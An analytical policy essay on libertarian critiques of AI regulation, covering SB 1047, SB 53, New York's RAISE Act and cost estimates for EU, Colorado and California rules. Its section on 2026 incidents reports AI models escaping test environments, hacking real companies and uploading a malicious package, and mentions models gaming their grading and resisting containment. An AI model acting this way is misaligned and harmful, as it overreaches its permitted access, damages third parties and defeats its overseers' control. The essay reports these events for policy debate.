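Libertarians often add that the fear of AI comes from films and novels. Thierer wrote that dystopian fiction drives much of the public's imagination about AI and much of the policy debate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* calls the risk of an AI apocalypse "highly speculative". The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reports that Cowen said he was never convinced AI would "turn us into paper clips", a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal until nothing else is left.

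Films may explain why some people believe in the danger, but those people could still be right. Some experts also believe in it and did not get their views from films, though experts can be wrong too. Alan Turing suggested in 1951, decades before *The Terminator*, that machines might eventually take control. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its risks. Later that month he, Altman and hundreds of others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

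Thierer's example of a failed prediction is a 1951 essay by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Thierer, Russell predicted that human life would end by 2000 unless the world united under one government. Thierer leaves out a third outcome that Russell allowed for, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population. None of the three happened, so Russell was still badly overconfident.

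His failure is weaker evidence about whether nuclear weapons were dangerous. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the 49 years after he wrote, the world would still have had a 61 percent chance of reaching 2000 without one. Also, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

### What the 2026 failures show

When Thierer wrote his study, no AI system had done much harm by pursuing a goal against its developer's wishes, so critics could reasonably call the danger speculative. In summer 2026, four leading developers reported that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

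Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. According to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers gave its Claude models hacking tasks and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident, which is not one of the four.

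According to a December 2026 Reuters report, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, which Meta confirmed. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

These incidents show that current models can break into real companies without anyone intending it, and that several of the best-funded laboratories failed to contain a dangerous test. They also support part of Carlsmith's argument, because Anthropic's models kept pursuing a goal when their developers would have wanted them to stop. They provide little evidence for his later steps. A system could be this reckless and still be far from able to defeat humanity. People had also told the models to hack, and Anthropic's report does not describe a model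 trying to gain lasting power or resist shutdown.

A libertarian can point out that the harm was limited and that the victims were identifiable and could sue. But a lawsuit helps only if somebody discovers the intrusion and survives it. The incidents also count against any rule that applies only when a company releases a model, since these models did their damage during tests. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have covered damage during tests better, because it included security duties for the data centers where companies tested their models.

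In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *Forbes Australia*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. In 2023 Thierer had cited a 2022 essay by Christiano for its point about how hard it would be to get the world to stop building powerful AI. Christiano already thought in that essay that such systems had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, but the short timeframe is new.

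On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. These employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a delay would cost their employers money, so their fears are better evidence than an outsider's. But "many" is imprecise, laboratories attract people who already worry about AI, and the employees' fears don't establish how likely extinction is.

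### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the R Street Institute, the bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also direct the administration to seek international agreements on safety.

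Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue that the bill would damage growth, competition, national security and free speech. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. The figure gives some idea of how much economic activity a pause could disrupt, but it measures spending rather than benefits and has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

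They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. Earlier in 2026 he proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies and use the returns for public programs, and a pause would shrink those returns. This is a fair point about the budget but not much of a contradiction, because someone can want the public to share the profits from today's AI and also want to stop companies from building AI that might kill people.

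Their complaint about government power is harder to answer. A department that decides which computations are legal, and can enforce its decisions with long prison sentences, could easily misuse that authority, and officials would have little reason to lift a pause that has no end date. Thierer's old question about rivals also applies, because Chinese laboratories are only months behind and could soon take the lead if a pause bound only American companies. The bill calls for international agreements to address this problem, but negotiations may not produce a treaty.

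The factual side of the debate has changed most since 2023. Opponents of licensing can no longer dismiss uncontrolled behavior by AI as fiction, although extinction remains a prediction. Rival governments still have not agreed to a pause, so the practical objections have held up better than the charge that the risks are speculative.

The sources of the proposals have also changed. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing, and libertarians warned against it. By 2026 Sanders wanted a ban, and in June the Trump administration used export-control law to take two Anthropic models off the market. A few weeks later Smith, who had once asked for a licensing agency, told Fortune (2026) that companies faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A licensing law with published standards and deadlines would have given companies more certainty than the June order did, so libertarians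 now have to compare licensing with improvised federal control as well as with the open market they prefer.

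## Rules for the largest AI models in California and New York, 2024–2026

Congress did not adopt the licensing proposals of 2023, and the debate over requirements for frontier models moved to the states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed a heavily amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By March 2026 both California and New York had enacted lighter laws.

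### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not create a license. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model (gave it further training) became the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

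The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations had cost $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing had then halved, only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations would have met the test.

A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. It had to publish the plan, with sensitive parts removed.
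2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. Afterward, it had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

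Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Large data centers also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

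The attorney general enforced the main duties. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and then $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order, and victims could still sue under existing law.

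The shutdown duty covered only copies of the model that the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded.

### Newsom's veto and the size threshold

Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

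The R Street Institute welcomed the veto in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, arguing that law should address what AI systems do in practice rather than treat the creation of a powerful model as dangerous in itself. But Newsom agreed with R Street less than the article suggests. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that California might be right to act alone, and R Street quoted neither remark. His complaint about small models is also a reason for the law to cover more of them.

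Events soon gave that complaint some support. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, point to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying model. They conclude that DeepSeek had made the $100 million threshold more or less obsolete within months of the veto. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments and the later training in reasoning, but the total cost would have had to be many times that to reach the threshold.

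A size threshold is better at identifying the first developer to reach a new ability than those that follow. If computing needs keep falling at the pace Epoch AI estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a tenth as many in about 27 months. The threshold would then cover the leading laboratory but miss companies that reach the same ability two or three years later.

A law can instead cover models based on what they can do. Wiener's first draft also covered any model that performed about as well as the largest ones, and critics objected that this would cover start-ups with efficient models. Lawmakers therefore had to choose between missing some dangerous models and burdening some small companies. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models and update the definition, although they acknowledge that this gives officials power with less accountability.

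### Would SB 1047 have ended open models?

The most serious prediction was that the bill would end open models, which anyone can download and modify. Dean Ball made this prediction repeatedly. He was at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, when the bill appeared, and moved to Mercatus later that year. In February 2024 he warned in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

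He had good reason to say this about the first draft. It required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a covered model before training it. A developer who could not certify this had to prevent anyone from using the model to build another one that caused a critical harm. No company can guarantee that for a model that anyone is free to modify.

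Two months later, Marginal Revolution, the blog Tyler Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, published another warning from Ball. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) argued that the bill would make it nearly impossible to release open frontier models, because developers would need to be able to cut off a user's access. The final bill removed that problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this change and the $10 million fine-tuning threshold as responses to the open-source community.

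In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball still thought the final version would make future open frontier models "challenging, if not impossible." Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* similarly argued that developers would be liable when bad actors modified or misused their models.

Suppose a company releases an open model that cost $200 million to train. Criminals spend $50,000 removing its safeguards, then use it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. They have spent far too little to count as developers under the bill. The attorney general could sue the company, but would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court could consider how well the company tested the model and how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers.

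This is stricter than the law for most open software, whose licenses usually disclaim liability, but it isn't a ban. The final bill would have stopped a company from releasing an open model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm that the company couldn't reduce. Ball was right that nobody knew how courts would apply this standard, and a cautious company might have kept a safe model closed because of that uncertainty. The drafting also gave him some support, because the definition of a derivative model, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That seems to leave out the cheap changes anyone can make.

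Ball wrote that if releasing models openly without serious testing became wildly irresponsible, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of dealing with the problem, but he didn't think the world had reached that point in 2024. It was much closer by April 2026, when Winter and Bullock cited reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Anthropic could restrict access to the model, which it could not have done after publishing the weights.

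### Start-ups, departures and liability

Ball's early warning about start-ups also fitted the first draft better than the final bill. The original performance test could have covered a small company with an efficient model. The final version applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which few start-ups do. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, still argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against start-ups, because they build their products on frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* predicted that as spending rose, the bill would cover harmless open models and leave start-ups dependent on a few paid services. This indirect harm is plausible, but its size would have depended on how many open models developers withheld.

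The weakest prediction was that companies would leave California. Ball only hinted at it in February 2024, with a joking "hello, Austin!", and added that he wasn't sure whether the bill covered companies elsewhere. Business lobbyists made the prediction most firmly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) reported a consultancy's forecast that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away. R Street complained that the bill would let California regulate any AI company in America, and the bill did define a developer by what it trained, without mentioning where it was based. If R Street was right, moving to Texas would not have helped a company that still wanted Californian customers.

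Ball's fear of jail time was reasonable in April 2024, but lawmakers later removed the perjury provision. He also worried that using a chatbot to write one phishing email to water plant employees might count as a violation. Under the final text, the email alone would not have been a critical harm, which required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

Ball and R Street disagreed somewhat about liability. Ball feared that the duty of reasonable care would become "in essence, strict liability". R Street described targeted regulation combined with lawsuits as the better way to handle AI, and negligence lawsuits also depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. SB 1047 went further than ordinary negligence law because it let the attorney general act against an imminent danger before anyone was hurt, which is an advantage when the harm could kill thousands.

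R Street's broadest claim, that the approach would have "crippled" American AI, can't be tested because the law never took effect. The bill would probably have required audits and paperwork and delayed some releases, but R Street didn't estimate how long the delays might be. Large companies took these burdens seriously. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). These positions don't fit well with the theory of regulatory capture.

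### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, R Street expected that the debate over frontier models would shift to the federal government and that states would concentrate on discrimination by algorithms. Instead, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The New York legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She signed the amendments, which closely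 follow California's law, on March 27, 2026.

The table compares the vetoed bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
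| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | Safety plan and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
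| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Highest civil penalty for developers | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force from | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The biggest change is that both enacted laws let a developer release a risky model as long as it publishes the required documents and follows its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures its models and handles incidents, but neither law sets a minimum standard for these practices. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets a company drop a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training, but doesn't let it secretly break a pledge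 that is still in effect.

Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish basic information about them and report incidents, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It includes a loss of control or theft of weights that kills or injures someone, a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 probably don't qualify, since they caused no known injuries and the company found no attempt at concealment. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover them because it required reports of incidents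 that only increased the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted on its own.

### What the enacted laws can test

It is too early to judge how well developers comply with these laws. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first required public summary is not due until 2027. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and its first summary is due in 2028. Even if developers reported no incidents, that would not show that they had complied, because California's definition of an incident leaves out most of those short of a disaster.

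The effects of SB 53 can't settle the argument over SB 1047 either. The libertarian case against SB 1047 depended mainly on its ban on risky releases, its uncertain liability and its audits, and lawmakers dropped all three from SB 53. Ball could still be right about SB 1047 even if American companies keep releasing open models under SB 53. If they stop, SB 53 is an unlikely cause, because it doesn't hold them responsible for what others do with a downloaded model, and they may have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

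Company relocations are a poor test of these laws' effects for a similar reason. SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are based, and New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would avoid California's taxes but would still have these duties.

The new laws are a reasonable test of R Street's 2024 warning that other states might copy California and create a "compliance nightmare". New York did follow, but it copied the definitions and most of the wording, so a developer can largely use the same framework and model reports in both states and satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Other states could still pass different rules, and New York has already added a requirement of its own. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two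 years, and pay a share of the program's running costs. They cannot legally operate a frontier model in the state without this statement.

The filing requirement looks like a license, but the law does not make filing depend on whether a model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A libertarian could reasonably worry about future requirements, because the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

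### The case against the narrower laws

Libertarians still opposed the bills after they were narrowed. The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* claims that SB 53 gives regulators "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe". The Act gives them no such power. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about risk, but cannot block a model because it seems dangerous.

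The article is more persuasive about the combined burden of many AI laws. Newsom signed several others that autumn, on chatbots for minors, pricing algorithms and AI-generated content. Each may be tolerable alone, but a national company has to follow all of them because California is too large a market to give up.

In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer added that states lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge frontier models. This would have been a strong objection to SB 1047, which called for a state board with a weapons expert and let the attorney general see unredacted safety plans. Ball had warned that such plans might contain classified material. The objection matters less for SB 53, under which officials collect reports and enforce the company's own promises. Both states allow their agencies to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents,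 if one is created.

### Do these rules slow innovation?

The main reply is that the largest developers were already doing most of what the new laws require. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily as standard practice, but it wanted a mandate because some companies' reports were inconsistent or incomplete. For a company that already publishes a framework and a detailed report on each new model, the additional cost is mostly legal review and incident reporting. The added safety is modest for the same reason, although the law makes it harder for a company to break its promises quietly.

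Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's outlook. They praise the hands-off approach to the early internet and think new technology has usually done more good than harm. But they reject the assumption that every safety rule trades innovation for security. They argue that reporting duties, whistleblower protections and government testing would place little burden on developers and would prepare officials to respond sensibly if AI became dangerous. In their view, a government that knew nothing about frontier models would be more likely to panic and regulate badly.

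Their best example is a federal rule, proposed by the Biden administration, that would have required developers to report safety tests and security measures for their most advanced models. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. This leaves out the substantial work of testing, so the estimate is fair only for companies that would run the tests anyway. In their comments on the proposal, the affected companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Those comments are better evidence of a low burden than a supporter's estimate, since companies usually complain about costs they expect to pay.

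A libertarian can answer that small rules tend to grow, and Winter and Bullock themselves write that regulation is often hard to undo. They would next require audits, which they call "fairly minimal" if well designed. SB 1047 included audits, but neither enacted law requires them. Ball thought audits might eventually be a good idea, but only under federal supervision. The argument that developers already do what the rules require voluntarily is weaker for audits, because an outside auditor who found a serious problem could delay a release.

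## Estimates of what AI laws cost, 2021–2026

The frontier-model laws in California and New York put their main duties on a few large developers. Laws on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing can apply to thousands of companies, including many that use AI but don't develop it, and opponents have estimated much higher costs for them. They most often quote €31 billion for the EU's AI Act and 30,000 lost jobs for Colorado's 2024 law. The official estimate for a package of California privacy rules was $3.5 billion. All three figures are forecasts made before the duties applied to anyone.

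### The EU's 17 percent

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The developer of such a system must check its training data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust.

The European Commission paid for a study of what its proposed AI requirements would cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop as their standard unit. They listed the tasks each duty would involve, estimated the minutes each would take, and priced staff time at €32 an hour. With outside testing and extra staff, the total came to €29,277 a year, or 17.22 percent of the system's development cost.

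That is the cost for a developer that does none of this work already, but most do some of it because they have to check that their software works before they can sell it. Renda and colleagues estimated that by 2025 existing practice would reduce the extra cost to €18,629, or 11 percent. They also assumed that only one AI system in ten would be high-risk.

The 17 percent figure could be too low. Most of the experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and doubling that rate would raise the figure to about 24 percent. The estimate also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. But the method treats a €1.7 million system as ten standard units, and such a system probably doesn't need ten times the paperwork. The study describes at length how AI can harm people's rights and safety, but it doesn't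 estimate the monetary value of preventing those harms.

### How 17 percent became €31 billion

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published its own estimate, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The paper also predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Amazon and Google fund.

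The €31 billion estimate can be reproduced from the Commission's study. The study's higher forecast of European AI investment totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17.22 percent of that is €31.3 billion. Applying the percentage to all investment is right only if every AI system in Europe is high-risk and no developer already does any of the required work.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, made both objections in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) and called the total grossly exaggerated. It pointed out that the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. Mueller's report had counted about 35 percent of the economy as high-risk because it included whole sectors, such as education. The draft covered only certain uses in education, such as software that grades students or decides whom to admit.

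The table recalculates the five-year total from the study's own figures, using its higher investment forecast.

| Share of AI systems covered | If developers start from nothing | With credit for existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10 percent | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15 percent | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 35 percent | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
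| 100 percent | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

Giving companies credit for what they already do lowers the estimated cost by less than a quarter, while applying the rules to one AI system in ten instead of all of them lowers it by nine-tenths. Mueller agreed that the share of systems covered mattered most. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), he defends his figure partly by saying that it includes the cost of a quality management system, a set of formal procedures for controlling product development. But the calculation reaches €31 billion without that cost.

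CEPS's reply also omitted the study's separate estimate for certification by an outside assessor, which would have added about €2.0 billion to the €2.4 billion in the 10 percent row. Much of that cost no longer applies, because the final Act lets most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems.

The five years covered by the €31 billion forecast have ended, and the Act's high-risk duties did not apply during them. Companies therefore spent nothing on those duties except what they chose to spend on preparation. The figure still appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

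A newer figure may have a similar problem. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the Act at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. This matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, while its upper estimate for the EU was €726 million. If DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from the study, it is quoting a global cost in a debate about Europe.

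### General-purpose models and the delay

None of these calculations covers general-purpose models, because legislators added the rules for them after 2021. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

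The 17 percent figure assumes a €170,000 system, so it can't be applied to frontier models, which cost far more to build. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published while legislators were still negotiating, compared the cost of compliance with the total investment in a model, which is the more useful measure. A €5 million testing program is 5 percent of a €100 million project and 0.5 percent of a €1 billion one.

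The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but companies objected that they lacked technical standards setting out how to comply. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that most of about 35 planned standards would not be ready until the end of 2025 or early 2026, and that a company might need 6 to 12 months to implement one.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The proposal would also let companies use sensitive personal data to check their systems for bias and would expand supervised testing programs, according to the Council of the EU.

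Waiting for the standards should save money, because a company that builds a compliance program without them may have to redo it. The delay also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protections for longer, and it means nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost in practice.

### Colorado's law and the 30,000 jobs

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's job, education, loan, home, insurance, health care, or legal or government services. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with stated reservations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

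The vendor of the résumé-ranking software would have had to tell employers what kinds of data it had used for training, how it had tested for bias, and which uses were inappropriate. An employer would have needed a risk-management policy and a yearly impact assessment. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, explain any rejection, let them correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human. An employer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Employers with fewer than 50 workers could have skipped the policy and the assessment under certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

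The forecast that opponents quote comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank that favors free enterprise. It used REMI, a commercial model that traces how a change in one industry affects jobs, prices and sales in the rest of a region's economy. REMI can't work out what a law costs. Somebody has to enter the size of the initial shock, and the institute tried several:

| Assumption entered in the model | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
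|---|---|---|
| Venture investment grows 17 percent less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture investment grows 39.6 percent less | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector adds 40 percent less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Costs rise 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The first two assumptions come from the study of venture deals after the GDPR. In the third row, the institute rounded that study's 39.6 percent drop in money per deal to 40 percent. It then applied that figure to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, which makes up a fifth of the state's economy. This multiplied the job losses by 40. The institute justified the step by calling lost venture capital only "the tip of the iceberg". But the GDPR study did not measure the growth of a technology sector, and many technology companies neither depend on venture capital nor build systems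 that decide who gets a job or a loan. The figure of 30,000 lost jobs rests on an assumption about the law, and no evidence from Colorado supports it.

The last row covers companies that use AI in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. The institute assumed their costs would rise by 1 percent, a figure it called "highly conservative" and chose partly because it had so little data. But 1 percent is not a cautious guess. It applies to everything a hospital or bank spends, including salaries and rent, and the cloud-computing study of the GDPR estimated a rise of 0.16 percent for service companies. If job losses shrink in proportion, that would mean about 6,400 jobs instead of 40,000. The GDPR study left out some costs, so the true burden of a law like Colorado's could be higher than its estimate.

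The institute compared these outcomes with a Colorado that had no such law. It did not estimate how many companies the law would cover, and it mostly left out effects on consumers, such as the benefit to an applicant who avoids discrimination. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, warned that rules like Colorado's would cost Florida $38 billion. That estimate has even less support, because according to the Common Sense Institute it rests solely on an assumed 1 percent drop in productivity.

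These forecasts were never tested in Colorado, because no employer ever had to comply with the 2024 law. In August 2025 legislators moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that begins in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations and human review.

Companies can still react to a law before it takes effect. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion article in The Colorado Sun, cites a report in which the Colorado Chamber Foundation claims that the state's AI law helped drive technology companies away. Some may well have left or canceled plans because of the law. But the foundation belongs to a business lobby, and companies leave states for many reasons, so testing the claim requires comparing Colorado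 with similar states that had no such law.

### California's shrinking estimate

California's rules came from the state's privacy regulator, which also paid for the first estimate. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a package that included cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and rules on automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions would let people find out how a company had used automated decision-making on them and, in some cases, refuse it.

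The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put the first-year cost of the agency's rules at $3.5 billion for an estimated 52,326 businesses. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of this. The rules on automated decisions, the part closest to AI regulation, accounted for $835 million (with a range of $358 million to $1.4 billion), less than a quarter of the total.

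The rules applied to companies with more than about $28 million in revenue, and to smaller ones that handled the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The number of such businesses was also uncertain. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the assessment, gave a range of 13,000 to 52,000. If the rules covered 13,000 businesses and the cost for each stayed the same, the first-year total would be about $870 million.

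The agency compared the new rules with a California without them, allowing for the privacy laws that companies already followed elsewhere. Unlike the European and Colorado estimates, this one counted some benefits, which averaged almost $19 billion a year over ten years and came entirely from reduced cybercrime. The agency could not find the data to put a value on less discrimination or more privacy, so these benefits are not evidence that the rules on automated decisions were worth their cost.

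The wider forecasts are doubtful, whether they show losses or gains. The model predicted up to 126,000 fewer jobs in 2030 and 241,000 more by 2036, so quoting only one of these numbers would be misleading. The Department of Finance asked the agency to explain why privacy rules would raise investment across the state by nearly 36 percent.

Business groups said the estimate was too low. CMC (2024), a consultancy whose analysis was published by the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), objected that the estimate left out companies outside California that sell to Californians and ignored lost productivity. It also said an arithmetic error had inflated the losses from cybercrime. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) adds that slowing the adoption of automated tools even slightly could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Any estimate of the total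 cost is incomplete without the out-of-state companies. The figure of tens of billions assumes that AI would add 7 percent to the state's economy and that the rules would block part of that gain, but an opt-out right might not block much of it.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, and its estimates fell:

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions, first year | $834 million | $143 million |
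| Whole package, first year | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Whole package, ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

The ten-year figures appear in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) attributes the drop in first-year costs to narrower definitions and to lighter audits that companies could phase in. The automated-decision rules account for only about $700 million of the $2.3 billion saving, and the audits and other parts of the package account for the rest.

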